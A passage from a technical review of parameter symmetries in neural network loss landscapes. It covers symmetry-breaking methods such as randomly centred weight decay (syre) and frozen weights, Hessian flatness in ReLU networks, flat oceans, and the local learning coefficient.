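ℓ(φ) + γ‖φ − θ₀‖².

Syre leaves all the symmetries of the network's own loss intact. It moves the centre of the weight decay penalty from zero to θ₀, so without weight decay its only effect is to shift the starting point.

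In the two-weight network, the origin is no longer stationary because the penalty now slopes down from it towards θ₀. When weight decay is weak, the origin was a saddle before the offset was added, so the small push from the offset is enough for gradient descent to escape. The offset helps much less when weight decay is strong. With λ = 2 (so γ = 1) and θ₀ = (0.01, 0.02), the minimum moves from the origin to about (0.027, 0.033). The product of the weights is then about 0.0009, compared with a target of 1, so the unit is no longer dead but passes on almost no signal.

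Ziyin and colleagues prove that with probability 1, the new loss has no reflection symmetry at all. They make two assumptions:

- The original loss has only countably many reflection symmetries, as with sign changes and permutations.
- There are only countably many ways to give the loss a reflection symmetry by subtracting a linear function that changes only across the mirror.

A reflection leaves the penalty unchanged only if its mirror contains θ₀. A random θ₀ lies on one of countably many mirrors with probability zero. A reflection could also change both the loss and the penalty in ways that cancel. Because any reflection changes the penalty by at most a linear function, the second assumption leaves only countably many such cases, which also have probability zero.

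The theorem holds for arbitrarily small offsets, but small offsets break the symmetry only weakly. At a point on an original mirror, the slope away from the mirror is of order γσ₀, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the offsets. Ziyin and colleagues recommend a σ₀ of 0.01/√d for a layer of width d, which is a hundredth of the usual initialisation scale. For d = 512 and γ = 0.0005, the typical push on each weight is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Their guarantee of breaking N reflections by a given amount with a given probability requires γσ₀ to grow in proportion to N.

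### Offsets and continuous symmetries

Continuous symmetries can bring infinitely many mirrors. The loss (x² + y² − 1)², for example, is symmetric about every line through the origin. One of these lines always passes through θ₀, so that reflection survives. Ziyin and colleagues therefore propose a second version with a slightly different coefficient Dⱼ for each weight:

ℓ(φ) + γ Σ Dⱼ(φⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)².

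They prove that a surviving reflection must leave θ₀ in place and can only reverse individual weights about their own centres. If the original loss has only finitely many mirrors for each such combination of weights, with probability 1 no reflection survives.

These theorems are about the symmetries of the loss, not its stationary points. For stationary points, a short argument shows that the offset alone is enough. At a stationary point, ∇ℓ(φ) + 2γ(φ − θ₀) = 0, so

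θ₀ = φ + ∇ℓ(φ)/(2γ).

This map from weights to centres plays the same role as the map from weights to coefficients in the proof for the generalised L2 penalty, where the coefficients vary and the centre stays at zero. Sard's theorem therefore implies that, for almost all θ₀, every stationary point is isolated and has a non-singular Hessian. The circular valley still has a reflection symmetry, but its circle of minima has shrunk to one minimum and one saddle, both isolated.

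The formula for θ₀ never divides by a weight, so weights equal to zero need no separate treatment. The table compares the options for a two-layer linear network, using random coefficients and centres.

| Penalty | Is a dead unit still stationary? | Do flat manifolds remain? | Surviving reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coefficients, centred on zero | Yes | Yes | All reflections of the hidden layer |
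| One coefficient per weight, centred on zero | Yes | No | Sign changes |
| Equal coefficients, random centre | No | No | Those whose mirror contains the centre |
| One coefficient per weight, random centre | No | No | Typically none |

Ziyin and colleagues kept the coefficients equal in all their experiments, so the last version remains untested.

With normalisation layers, an offset makes stationary points possible again. Taking the dot product of the stationarity condition with the weights w gives ‖w‖² = θ₀·w, so w can't be longer than θ₀. At the recommended offset, the weights would have to shrink to about a hundredth of their initial size to reach such a point, and the noise in SGD would normally keep them much larger.

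### Where syre helps

Syre has little effect on ordinary training. Ziyin and colleagues found no significant difference in test accuracy over ten runs for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, as long as the offset stayed below 0.2/√d.

Syre helps in settings that cause collapse. With strong weight decay or scaled-down inputs, ordinary four-layer networks on MNIST learned low-rank features and lost much of their accuracy, while networks with syre kept both rank and accuracy high. The measured rank counts every eigenvalue above 10⁻⁴, so a high rank doesn't mean the features are strong. A weak signal can still be enough for a classifier, because its predictions depend only on the order of the scores. Using less weight decay might also have prevented the collapse.

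Syre has a more practical benefit for networks that learn a series of tasks. Ziyin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on ten versions of MNIST, each with the pixels in a different order. With ordinary weight decay, the network collapsed completely after the sixth task, but with syre it did not. They also trained a simulated walking robot on ground whose friction changed every 5 million steps. On average over five runs, the standard learning algorithm soon lost performance, while adding syre maintained performance and did better than weight decay alone.

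Another test used SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Users normally discard the last layer because the layer before it gives better features. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, 70% of the eigenvalues of the last layer's features were nearly zero, and syre reduced this to 0%. The accuracy of a classifier using these features rose from 22.2% to 32.5%. With features from the layer before, accuracy was 46.8% without syre and 46.2% with it. Ziyin and colleagues attribute about half of the gap between the layers to symmetry, but the gain of 10.3 points is closer to 40% of it. The gain has little practical value if users discard the last layer.

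Syre increased memory use by at most 8% in the reported tests. Time per batch rose by about 5% for ResNet, but by about 20% for a vision transformer at batch sizes of 128 and 256.

### Freezing weights

Lim and colleagues remove symmetries by changing the network itself. In their main method, a few randomly chosen incoming weights of each hidden unit keep fixed random values throughout training. Each unit has a different pattern of frozen positions, so the units are no longer interchangeable. Their other method replaces the activation function with

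σ(x) = sigmoid(Fx) ⊙ x,

where F is a fixed random matrix and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each unit's output then depends on the inputs of all the units in its layer, in a different way for each unit.

Lim and colleagues prove that the new activation function commutes with no permutation or rescaling of the units. For frozen weights, they prove only that permutation symmetries disappear, and only when the frozen values are zero. Rescaling symmetries remain in that case because multiplying zero by a constant gives zero. They believe that the non-zero values they use in practice also remove rescaling symmetries. This is clear for a single ReLU unit, since rescaling it would change its frozen weights.

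Frozen weights don't necessarily remove the symmetries of attention layers. Each frozen weight removes at most one generator, so removing all 4,096 generators of a query–key pair in GPT-2 takes at least 4,096 frozen weights.

Freezing weights resembles fixing the coordinates of a molecule, but it usually also restricts the network. A molecule can always move to a position where the fixed coordinates have the required values. A ReLU unit can rescale to match one frozen weight of the right sign, but generally not several. In the MNIST network, Lim and colleagues froze 64 incoming weights per hidden unit, and about 11% of all weights in total. Most of the frozen values had a standard deviation of 1, which made them far larger than typical trainable weights, and this large size was important for the method to work.

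Lim and colleagues also prove that networks with frozen weights can approximate any continuous function if the number of frozen weights per unit grows more slowly than the fourth root of the width. In the proof, a four-layer network with frozen weights exactly reproduces an ordinary two-layer network. They note that the four-layer network then has at least as many symmetries as the two-layer one, so freezing weights doesn't guarantee that each function has only one set of weights.

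### Interpolating between trained networks

Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually produces a network that performs badly, partly because units in the same position may compute different things. Lim and colleagues measured the barrier, which is the test loss of the averaged network minus the mean test loss of the two originals. Git Re-Basin, the main baseline, reorders the units of one ordinary network to match those of the other. Pairs of asymmetric networks share the same frozen values and need no matching.

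| Network and dataset | Ordinary | Git Re-Basin | New activation | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet20, 8 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, research paper citations | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Frozen weights gave the lowest barrier in each case. In all 300 small ResNets with frozen weights, the training loss also never rose along the straight line from initial to trained weights. The same was true of 87% of the ResNets with the new activation, excluding 24 that diverged in training, and of 26% of ordinary ones.

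Removing symmetry may not be the only reason for these results. Two networks with the same large frozen weights share part of their computation, which could itself make averaging easier. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the large values may change the loss surface in other ways. They also tried to break permutation symmetry by freezing the biases of a ResNet20 at different values, but unlike in the attention experiments, the biases were not redrawn for each batch. This didn't work. The average barrier was between 3.8 and 10.6, higher than for the ordinary network.

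### Bayesian training and the cost of freezing

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting. A common method approximates this distribution by one Gaussian. Permutations make this difficult, because the true distribution has an identical peak for every reordering of the units. Lim and colleagues trained ten networks of each kind for 50 epochs, with these average test accuracies in percent:

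| Network and dataset | Ordinary | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
| 16-layer fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 13.5 | 55.2 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 82.0 | 81.9 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 75.7 | 77.4 |
| ResNet20 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 56.8 | 58.4 |

The 16-layer network barely learned without frozen weights. The other differences were small, and ResNet20 showed no gain on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the advantage was larger after 25 epochs, at 49.3% with frozen weights against 46.8% without. An ordinary network with the same number of trainable weights reached 46.5%, so the gain didn't come from having fewer weights to train.

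Networks with frozen weights had a smoother loss surface along straight lines, but in ordinary training they learned more slowly and were less accurate than standard networks. Standard ResNets took an average of 11 epochs to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while those with the most and largest frozen weights took up to 72. Across two sets of 10,000 small ResNets, the average test accuracy was 73.8% for standard networks and 64.0% for those with frozen weights.

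Ziyin and colleagues compared syre directly with frozen weights. The two methods lowered the barrier between MNIST networks about equally, and vision transformers were more accurate with syre in settings that provoke collapse. In a regression where each weight is a product of two numbers, the model collapsed with frozen weights but not with syre. However, the frozen values in that regression had a scale of only 0.01, and Lim and colleagues had found that large values matter.

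### The case for keeping symmetries

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), who include all three creators of syre, argue in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that the mirrors that trap some networks also help explain why deep learning works. In this paper, the loss stays symmetric throughout. "Symmetry breaking" means that the weights leave a mirror, and "restoration" means that they return to one.

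Part of the evidence is that networks with very small initial weights tend to learn in jumps. In an experiment where one network learned to imitate another, the loss fell fastest when nearly identical hidden units separated. The network starts out behaving like a much smaller one and becomes more complex as units separate.

Weight decay has the opposite effect, merging similar units. Ziyin and colleagues conjecture that any two units that remain different after training must be at least a certain distance apart. This would limit the number of distinct units however wide the layer is, and might explain why very wide networks don't overfit more. They prove a special case, and in their experiments with weight decay, the rank of the hidden features stopped growing as they widened the network.

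They also studied neural collapse, in which a trained classifier's last layers give almost the same features to all images of one class. A standard ResNet18 showed this on CIFAR-10, but the variation within each class returned when they removed the permutation symmetry with syre. This suggests that neural collapse depends on symmetry, but not that the collapse is useful. Removing the symmetries had no significant effect on accuracy in the earlier syre experiments with the same architecture and dataset.

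Their example with a continuous symmetry is the deep linear network. They prove that SGD selects minima where every layer of one network represents the data in the same way as every layer of another, up to rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth. This requires breaking part of the flat manifold's symmetry, which the noise in SGD does without any added term. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025), by the same group, extends the earlier results on rescaling to every continuous symmetry that changes the norm of the weights. This leaves rotations and reflections as the main symmetries for syre to remove.

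*Exploring the Energy Landscape of RBMs* (2025) also links broken symmetry to learning in stages. It reports that training breaks a rotational symmetry in restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn a probability distribution over their inputs. The test rotates the singular vectors of the weight matrix and compares the distribution of the weights before and after. This measures a symmetry of the trained weights, which need not be a symmetry of the loss.

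Ziyin and colleagues concede that symmetry alone may not be enough, because most of their examples also need weight decay or noise. It may not be necessary either, since other mechanisms could produce some of the same effects.

Adding symmetry on purpose can compress a network, which is the strongest practical argument for symmetry. Ziyin replaced every weight of a ResNet18 with a product of two numbers, which gives each weight its own rescaling symmetry. With ordinary weight decay, many of the products shrank below 10⁻⁶, and setting them to zero had no noticeable effect. The network reached about 93% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the original. It took about as long to train and, at a batch size of 128, used less than 10% more memory.

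## Trained networks: how much of the flatness comes from symmetry

Even if we removed every exact symmetry from a trained network, its loss would still be nearly flat in most directions. The Hessian typically has a few large eigenvalues and a very large cluster close to zero. There are far too few rescaling symmetries to explain this cluster, and permutation symmetries are discrete, so they create no zero modes. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) nevertheless attributes the cluster to these two kinds of symmetry.

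Kühn and Rosenow trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. It has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and ten outputs, which makes 410,880 weights without biases. Each hidden unit has one rescaling symmetry, which gives 256 flat directions, and the shift symmetry of the softmax adds 128. These 384 are fewer than one in a thousand of the directions in weight space, yet Kühn and Rosenow expect high curvature in only 900, so symmetry would explain little of the flatness.

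A ReLU network may inherit the much larger symmetry of a linear network in a weakly broken form, which is consistent with the near-zero eigenvalues that have been measured. However, exactly flat directions in small ReLU networks seem to come mostly from the training data and from inactive hidden units.

### From a linear network to a ReLU network

Kühn and Rosenow interpolate between a linear network and a ReLU network using leaky ReLU units, which output z for positive z and (1 − ε)z for negative z. The network is linear at ε = 0 and an ordinary ReLU network at ε = 1.

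A network with two hidden units is small enough to solve by hand. Let its output be b₁g(a₁x) + b₂g(a₂x), where g is the leaky ReLU, and set a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = −1. Suppose the inputs x are symmetric around zero with variance 1, and the same weights generate the targets, so the error is zero. The Hessian of half the mean squared error then has eigenvalues

0, 0, ε² and (2 − ε)².

In the linear network, only the sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ affects the output, so three of the four directions are flat. Two of them are the rescalings, which stay flat for every ε. The third shifts some of the signal from one unit to the other. When ε is positive, this shift makes the output steeper for positive inputs and shallower for negative ones, or the reverse.

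The ε² has a general explanation. When the error is zero, the curvature in any direction is the average squared rate at which the outputs change. Moving along a symmetry direction of the linear network doesn't change its output, so with leaky units the outputs change at a rate proportional to ε, and the curvature is proportional to ε².

This doesn't guarantee that the eigenvalue is still small at ε = 1. In the two-unit example, the last two eigenvalues are both 1 at ε = 1. We therefore have to measure whether ReLU breaks the symmetry only weakly.

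Kühn and Rosenow measured it in a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs, again with zero error. The linear version has 400 zero modes among its 460 weights. As ε rose from 0 (linear) to 1 (ReLU), the 20 rescaling modes stayed at zero, and almost all the other eigenvalues that started at zero grew in proportion to ε². A small gap still separated them from the large eigenvalues.

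Three modes, one for each output, joined the large ones at about ε = 0.5. ReLU units never output negative numbers, so the gradients of the network's outputs have a non-zero average, which adds one large eigenvalue per output.

### Overlap with the symmetry directions

Small eigenvalues alone don't show that the flat directions are the old symmetry directions. To check this, Kühn and Rosenow define the overlap of a unit eigenvector pᵢ of the ReLU network's Hessian as

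oᵢ = ‖Ppᵢ‖²,

where P projects onto the zero modes of the linear network. The overlap is 1 if the eigenvector lies entirely within that subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

On average, a random direction's overlap with the subspace equals the subspace's share of all dimensions. For the 460-weight network this is 400/460, or 0.87, so an overlap near 1 is weak evidence. The near-zero overlaps of the steepest eigenvectors are more informative.

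### The test on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 classifier reached about 53% test accuracy, which is normal for a plain fully connected network. For the linear comparison, Kühn and Rosenow copied its trained weights and removed the ReLUs but kept the softmax. Because of the softmax's shift symmetry, only nine of the ten output dimensions matter.

They also whitened the images before training, which gave equal variance to the 100 directions in which the images vary most and left much less in the others. Those 100 directions hold 90% of the total variance. A linear map from 100 inputs to nine outputs has 900 entries, which accounts for the 900 steep directions. The table shows where the rest come from.

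| Directions in the linear comparison network | Number | Exact symmetries that remain with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of basis in the two hidden layers | 32,768 | 256 |
| First-layer changes that later layers map to zero | 350,336 | 0 |
| Softmax shifts | 128 | 128 |
| Changes that matter only for low-variance inputs | 26,748 | 0 |
| High curvature | 900 | – |

Most of the predicted flatness comes from the first layer. The output depends on only nine combinations of the 128 signals in the first hidden layer. The incoming weights can therefore change the signals in the other 119 dimensions without affecting the output.

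Kühn and Rosenow computed only the leading 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors of the ReLU network, because storing the full Hessian would take more than a terabyte. All but nine of the 900 steepest eigenvectors had overlaps near zero with the linear network's flat subspace, compared with 0.998 for a random direction. Together, the 5,000 eigenvectors covered 95% of the linear network's 900-dimensional steep subspace, while 5,000 random directions would cover about 1%. The other 405,880 eigenvectors cover the remaining 5%, so their average overlap with the flat subspace must be about 0.9999.

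The test locates the steep directions well but gives weaker evidence about why the rest are flat. The symmetry subspace contains 99.8% of all directions, so the flat ones would lie mostly inside it under almost any explanation of their flatness. The subspace also includes low-variance directions, which have nothing to do with the architecture.

The match was weaker under other conditions. Without whitening, coverage fell to 88% and the sharp change after the 900th eigenvector disappeared. In a three-layer version of the zero-error test, the steepest modes had overlaps of about 0.2, and most eigenvalues stopped following ε² before the network became a ReLU network. A fully connected network with 53% accuracy is also very different from the image classifiers in common use.

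Kühn and Rosenow tested one convolutional example, a linear network with random weights and a kernel of width 11. The network has 11 continuous symmetries if the convolution wraps around at the edges, but only one, a rescaling, if it doesn't. Even without wrapping, the 11 flattest eigenvectors had overlaps near 1 with the symmetry directions of the wrapped network. A random direction has an overlap of only 0.055, so this is strong evidence that the flatness comes from the symmetries, although the network is very simple.

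### Flatness from the data

If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it have no effect on the training loss. With 128 units in the first hidden layer, each such pixel gives 128 zero modes. Shifting these weights is an exact symmetry of the loss on that dataset, but not of the architecture. A pixel that varies slightly gives small eigenvalues. In linear regression, for example, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so an uncorrelated input with variance 0.0001 has curvature 0.0001.

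A network can also have more weights than the data constrain. At a perfect fit, n examples with m outputs each allow at most nm non-zero eigenvalues. This can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because 50,000 training images with nine effective outputs give 450,000 constraints, more than the number of weights. Arjevani makes the same objection more generally, noting that the cluster of eigenvalues near zero persists when there are far more examples than weights, and even when the loss is averaged over the whole data distribution.

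Arjevani's own explanation also starts from a nearby symmetric case, but uses a different symmetry. In one task, a network separates two clouds of points centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data distribution unchanged. At the minima in question, the network uses only the sum of the coordinates, so swapping the corresponding columns in a perturbation of the first layer doesn't change the Hessian. At typical minima of this form, no rescaling or permutation of the hidden units leaves the weights unchanged, so the symmetries of the weights don't explain this invariance.

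Such invariances force groups of eigenvalues to be equal and can force many to be zero. Returning to the original network splits these groups into the observed clusters and outliers. In most cases Arjevani studies, the directions along symmetry orbits make up a vanishing fraction of the zero modes.

ReLU networks can also look flatter than they are when the Hessian is computed by automatic differentiation. Arjevani gives the example of max(x − w, 0), averaged over normally distributed inputs x. The second derivative of this average at w = 0 is about 0.40. But the function is piecewise linear for any single input, so automatic differentiation returns zero for every input, and so for the average. The missing curvature comes from inputs that cross the kink as w changes. In a network's loss, this term is multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, so it vanishes in the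 zero-error tests but could affect the CIFAR-10 Hessian.

### Flat oceans

*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) constructs flat regions from a trained network's weights and data. A flat ocean is a convex region of weight space where the network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant, either exactly or within a set tolerance. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Rescaling orbits are usually curved, so they aren't convex. In the two-weight ReLU network, the half-plane of negative a is a simple flat ocean because the hidden unit is off there.

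In a larger network, changing one layer's weights can leave the outputs constant for several reasons:

- The signals entering the layer don't use every available dimension, so weights in the unused dimensions have no effect.
- The change alters the layer's signals only in ways that the later layers map to zero.
- A ReLU unit is off for some examples. Its incoming weights can then change freely as long as its input stays the same for the examples where it is on, and the change is too small to switch it on for others.

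For example, if a unit with three inputs is active only when the last two are zero, two of its three incoming weights can change slightly without changing the loss.

In their main experiments, Lanzillotta and Hofmann trained fully connected networks with 256 inputs and three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on 60,000 MNIST images. They tested for flatness on 10,000 of these images, which give 100,000 constraints on 67,210 weights. Even so, once the networks were accurate, between 16% and 64% of the weight directions in the second and third hidden layers had no first-order effect on the outputs. Unused input dimensions accounted for at most 7% of the directions. In the second layer, most of the flatness came from units that were off for some examples.

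Lanzillotta and Hofmann compared flat oceans with rescaling by combining the layers in networks of width 64. The oceans accounted for 94.3–94.7% of all directions that leave the outputs unchanged to first order. Adding the rescaling directions left only 0.2–1.2% unexplained, so rescaling symmetry accounted for about 5% of these directions.

This doesn't contradict the results on CIFAR-10, because Kühn and Rosenow mainly explain eigenvalues that are small but not zero. A ReLU gives some curvature to the symmetry directions of the linear network, but it also creates new zero modes by switching units off. These new flat directions depend on the configuration, as the caged spins of the XY model do.

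When Lanzillotta and Hofmann doubled the test set by adding new MNIST images, 94–99% of the flat subspace in the hidden layers remained flat, so the oceans were not an artefact of the chosen images. Networks trained on all 60,000 images also had larger flat subspaces than networks trained on only 1,000, when measured on the same 1,000 images.

The flat share of the weights varied greatly with the architecture. In the second layer, it rose from 7% at width 32 to 88% at width 256. At width 128, it fell from 80% with two hidden layers to zero with five, so these percentages are a poor guide to much deeper networks.

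### How flat, and how far

A zero eigenvalue describes only an infinitesimal step. To test larger steps, Lanzillotta and Hofmann moved the weights in random directions within the oceans until the outputs changed by more than 0.001. In the fully connected networks, the outputs stayed within this limit up to a distance of 0.316 in at least 90% of directions. This was at least 100 times the distance they could establish for random directions in the full weight space.

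The number of flat directions also depends on how small an eigenvalue must be to count as flat. In the width-64 networks, 34% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were below 10⁻⁸ in magnitude and 91% were below 10⁻⁴. The constructed oceans contained almost all the directions with eigenvalues below 10⁻¹⁴, but a smaller share at higher thresholds.

Some nearly flat directions lead to networks that solve the same task in a different way. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to remember three bits. Each network had 64 tanh units, which have no rescaling symmetry. From each trained network, the researchers repeatedly took a small step in a nearly flat direction and then corrected the weights to restore the outputs.

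The original network stored each of its eight possible memories as a fixed point, an internal state that doesn't change without new input. On one walk these fixed points disappeared and the internal state kept moving within eight separate regions, yet the network's accuracy stayed above 99.9%. A symmetry that only changes the coordinates of the internal state would have kept the fixed points.

Even the exact symmetries give zero eigenvalues only at stationary points, and large models may not be near one. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a sample of Wikipedia text and found very large negative eigenvalues, so the model was not at a minimum of that loss. The estimate used only ten iterations, and the text may differ from the training data, but the result is a reason to be cautious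 about applying findings from small networks near a minimum to large models.

### Degeneracy at particular weights

Some zero modes exist only at special points. If the target of the two-weight network is 0 instead of 1, the loss is ½(ab)², and its minima are the two axes. At (1, 0) the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 1, and the zero mode is the rescaling direction. At the origin both eigenvalues are zero, but the rescaling generator vanishes there, so neither zero mode comes from the rescaling symmetry.

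Singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models with such degenerate points, measures flatness by volume instead of by the Hessian. Let V(δ) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within δ of the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, give its behaviour for small δ as

V(δ) ≈ c δ^κ (−log δ)^(m−1),

where κ is the local learning coefficient, and c and m are constants for the point. For a minimum with d weights and no zero modes, κ = d/2. On a smooth valley with the Morse–Bott property, κ is half the number of curved directions, so each flat direction lowers it by ½. The isolated minimum of x⁴ has κ = ¼, because the width of the region grows as δ^¼.

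For the loss ½(ab)², κ is ½ at both (1, 0) and the origin, but m is 1 at (1, 0) and 2 at the origin. The origin therefore has more low-loss volume around it by a logarithmic factor. The Hessian there is zero, so it doesn't determine how fast the volume shrinks.

The local learning coefficient includes degeneracy from every source, so it can't isolate the part that comes from symmetry. It is also hard to calculate. Hitchcock and Hoogland test sampling methods on deep linear networks because exact values are known for them, and find that some methods give useful estimates for models with up to about 100 million weights.

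### What symmetry breaking can remove

Projection and eigenvalue shifting can handle the 384 exact symmetries of the CIFAR-10 network, but the linear comparison predicts 409,980 flat or nearly flat directions, so 409,596 remain. Projecting out the broken symmetries as well would interfere with training, because the loss changes along them. In the two-unit example, the broken symmetry is the direction that lets the output have different slopes for positive and negative inputs, which is possible in a ReLU network but not in a linear one.

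An L2 penalty also works on flat directions that nobody has identified. It can be constant along a curved orbit, as with the rotations of a linear hidden layer, but never along a straight line. A penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights therefore adds a curvature of 2λ in every direction within an exact flat ocean and has at most one minimum there, so equal coefficients are enough. Unequal coefficients or random centres are still useful for exact rotations, such as those in attention layers.

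Training along the formerly flat directions remains slow, as in deep linear networks. Kühn and Rosenow trained with λ = 0.0001, so with a step size of 1, gradient descent would need about 23,000 steps to shrink a displacement along such a direction by a factor of 100.

For methods that invert the Hessian, damping is simpler than eigenvalue shifting. It adds a constant to every eigenvalue when computing the step, so it needs no list of symmetries and limits steps along flat directions whatever their cause. The constant must be small compared with the curvature of the directions that matter, or it will slow progress along those too. If the spectrum has no clear gap, no single value separates the flat directions from the ones that matter.
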